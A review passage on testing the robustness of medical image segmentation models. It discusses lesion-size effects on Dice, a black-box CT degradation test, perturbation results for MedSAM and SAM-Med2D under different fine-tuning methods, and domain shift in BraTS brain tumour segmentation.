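When one score covers several lesions, the large ones can keep it high even if the small ones are missed, as with obstacles on a road. *Rethinking Evaluation of Multiple Sclerosis (MS) Lesion Segmentation Models* (2026) found that, in brain scans, the Dice of individual small lesions correlated only weakly with the Dice of the whole scan. *Metrics reloaded* recommends reporting results separately by object size when sizes vary, and treating very small structures as a detection problem.

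In the head and neck study, however, larger tumours lost more Dice under spike noise and strong Gaussian noise, with correlations of up to 0.62. Schanne and colleagues suggest that noise has more room to break up the outline of a large tumour. A simpler explanation is that small tumours had lower Dice scores on the clean scans, so their scores could not fall as far. A tumour that starts at 0.3, for example, can lose at most 0.3. Comparing the share of the clean score that each tumour kept would help to separate the two explanations.

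### Testing a closed product with a few local scans

A hospital that buys segmentation software usually can't inspect the network or its training data. *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation* (Highton, Chong and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test that needs only the software's output and a few of the hospital's own CT scans.

1. Local experts label the organ or lesion in each scan.
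2. A program removes the existing noise and calculates the X-ray measurements that a scanner would have made of the same body.
3. The program adds a fault and reconstructs the image.
4. The hospital runs the product on the original and the altered scans, and scores both outputs against the experts' labels.

Working with the measurements makes the noise more realistic. If Q X-ray photons set out towards a detector, the number expected to arrive is

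N = Q exp(−μL)

where L is the thickness of tissue and μ is its absorption, about 0.18 per centimetre for water. Of a million photons, about 27,000 get through 20 cm of water, but only 750 get through 40 cm. Photon counts vary randomly by about √N, so the typical error is 0.6% on the short path and 3.7% on the long one. Lowering Q imitates a lower X-ray dose. Adding equal Gaussian noise to every voxel would ignore the difference between the paths.

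To imitate an implant, the program inserts a steel cylinder into the spine before calculating the measurements, which produces bright and dark streaks. To imitate motion, it rotates all slices above or below a certain point, as if the patient had shifted partway through the scan.

Highton and colleagues tried the method on networks they had trained themselves, with 30 test scans per task. The table shows the results for outlining the liver. Each loss is a weighted average over several severities.

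| Network | Clean Dice | Loss from noise | Loss from metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D U-Net | 0.808 | 0.123 | 0.111 |
| 3D U-Net with clipped brightness | 0.908 | 0.217 | 0.155 |
| nnU-Net | 0.962 | 0.061 | 0.070 |

The network in the second row receives scans with brightness clipped to a range around that of the liver, so every value outside the range becomes the nearest limit. Clipping raised the network's score on clean scans but also increased the drop in score on degraded ones. Subtracting the average drop from the average clean score leaves about 0.69 for both networks in noise, and 0.75 for the clipped network against 0.70 for the plain one with metal. These averages don't support Highton and colleagues' conclusion that the clipped network performs worse on degraded scans. A buyer who compared only the drops would reject a network that is at least as good in all three conditions.

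nnU-Net, a widely used system that configures itself for each dataset, was the best of the three on every measure. Rigid motion barely affected any of them.

The severity weights have a weakness too. Highton and colleagues weighted the loss at each noise level by how often that level occurred in LUNA 16, a collection of lung scans. Noise of 10 Hounsfield units (the brightness scale of CT) received 82% of the total weight, and noise of 100 units or more received none. These weights suit a scanner that does not change, but the method is also meant to show what will happen as a scanner ages or a hospital changes its settings, when noise levels that are now rare may matter most. A hospital concerned about such changes should look at the loss at each noise level.

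The position of a simulated fault can also reveal an object's boundary. When the program put the motion break right below a lung nodule, some scores improved because the artificial edge coincided with the nodule's real one. Highton and colleagues therefore recommend random positions. Their motion test does not simulate breathing or heartbeats, which can distort or duplicate small structures within a slice.

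Thirty scans are enough to detect large losses but not small differences between products. Dice for nnU-Net on the liver has a standard deviation of 0.10, so the average over 30 scans has a standard error of almost 0.02. Five of the six authors work for Aival, a London company that may have a commercial interest in such tests.

### Medical versions of Segment Anything

In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two promptable models, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, which other teams had adapted from the Segment Anything Model for medical use. The five segmentation tasks were to outline skin lesions, bowel growths, brain tumours, and the disc and cup of the optic nerve head. The researchers applied 19 kinds of perturbation, some general, such as noise and pixelation, and others specific to one type of image, such as reflections in endoscopy.

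They set the strength of each perturbation by searching for settings that brought the structural similarity index (SSIM) between the clean and altered image into a fixed range, from 0.90–0.98 at level 1 to 0.50–0.59 at level 5. This prevents two blur functions from differing greatly at the same level, but it creates a problem for faults that affect only part of the image. A reflection that destroys everything beneath it and leaves the rest unchanged must cover 21% to 30% of the picture to reach level 3, and a reflection that large may hide the growth itself.

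The most harmful perturbations were a retinal-scan motion artefact and light reflections. Pixelation was the most harmful general one. Cui and colleagues stress that 9 of the 15 most harmful perturbations were specific to medical images, but the count is weak evidence of which group is worse because there were only 19 perturbations in total. After full fine-tuning, medical perturbations harmed both models more in three tasks, and general ones harmed them more in the other two, brain tumours and bowel growths.

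Fine-tuning, the further training that fits a model to a particular task, had a clearer effect. Full fine-tuning changes all of the model's parameters, while decoder-only tuning changes only the part that draws the outline. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of new ones, and an adapter adds small trainable layers. The table shows the published results averaged over the five tasks.

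| Model and fine-tuning | Clean IoU | Loss, general | Loss, medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSAM, full | 0.910 | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| MedSAM, decoder only | 0.898 | 0.019 | 0.027 |
| MedSAM, LoRA | 0.833 | 0.026 | 0.037 |
| SAM-Med2D, full | 0.896 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| SAM-Med2D, adapter | 0.880 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| SAM-Med2D, decoder only | 0.861 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| SAM-Med2D, LoRA | 0.767 | 0.053 | 0.057 |

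Full fine-tuning gave both models their best clean scores. It also gave SAM-Med2D its smallest losses under perturbation, but for MedSAM, decoder-only tuning was just as robust. LoRA did worst on average, but with MedSAM it had the smallest losses of all strategies under general perturbations on skin lesions and bowel growths. Its poor average with MedSAM comes mostly from the optic disc. Cui and colleagues' advice to prefer full fine-tuning is still reasonable, given its clean scores.

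The losses may be small partly because MedSAM was trained with prompt boxes drawn around the object, which already give its position and size. A program that drew an ellipse inside the box without using the image would score well on the optic disc, and its score would not drop under any image fault. In a clinic, though, someone has to find the lesion in the degraded scan before drawing the box.

In *RobustMedSAM*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that MedSAM reached a Dice of 0.80 on degraded images from 35 medical collections when prompted with boxes, but only 0.20 when prompted with three points inside the object. It also scored about 0.20 with points on clean images, so the image faults contributed almost nothing to the low score.

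Their own model combines MedSAM's image encoder with a decoder from RobustSAM, a version of the Segment Anything Model built to handle degraded photographs. With point prompts it scored 0.72 on degraded images, compared with 0.61 for the original Segment Anything Model. With box prompts it matched MedSAM. Its score with point prompts was lower on clean images, at only 0.62. This is probably because Li and colleagues used the correct outlines only for the degraded copy of each training image, and degraded the images in the same 12 ways as in the test, so the model may have adapted to those faults.

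### Other patients, protocols and annotators

A change of hospital can lower the score more than a severe simulated fault. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026) trained nnU-Net to outline brain tumours in MRI scans, then applied noise, blur, a bias field and contrast changes to 271 held-out scans. The strongest bias field lowered the mean Dice score only from 0.900 to 0.882, and noise had almost no effect. The bias field did little harm in MRI, where such faults occur in practice, although the strengths may differ from those in the PET and CT study.

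The researchers also submitted results for the challenge's official validation set, which contains scans from other patient groups.

| Region | Held-back training scans | Official validation set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tumour | 0.925 | 0.875 | 0.050 |
| Tumour core | 0.909 | 0.814 | 0.095 |
| Part that absorbs contrast agent | 0.869 | 0.782 | 0.087 |

These differences are three to five times the loss under the strongest bias field. The comparison is loose, because the first column comes from single networks and the second from an average of five, with slightly different settings. Shet and colleagues also limited the severities by eye, and stronger faults would have caused larger losses. On the validation set, the network mainly missed small tumours next to the main one. The results on familiar scans with noise or blur had given little reason to expect this.

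In daily use, a hospital has no labels from which to compute a Dice score, so it needs another way to detect poor segmentations. Under the strongest bias field, the uncertainty of a single network rose by only about 5%. Disagreement between three separately trained networks rose by 23% under the same bias field and by 31% under the strongest blur. Shet and colleagues could not test whether disagreement would also have flagged the missed tumours in the validation set.

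A simulated fault does not change the patient's anatomy or disease. In the head and neck study, 19 of the 20 test patients whose human papillomavirus (HPV) status was known had HPV-positive tumours. Thirty-six altered versions of their scans do not show how the network handles HPV-negative tumours or necks changed by surgery.

Scanning protocols, the settings and procedures for making a scan, differ in several properties at once, such as slice thickness, X-ray dose and the timing of a contrast agent, but most perturbation tests change only one property at a time. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) cites earlier work on MRI scans from several patient groups, in which a network performed much worse when scanners and protocols differed from those in training.

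Annotators also differ in where they draw a lesion's edge. If one doctor draws the edge of a round lesion covering 100 pixels one pixel further in than another does, their outlines have a Dice of 0.81. A perturbation test uses the same labels before and after the fault is added, so it can't measure how much the score would fall at a hospital whose doctors outline lesions more tightly.
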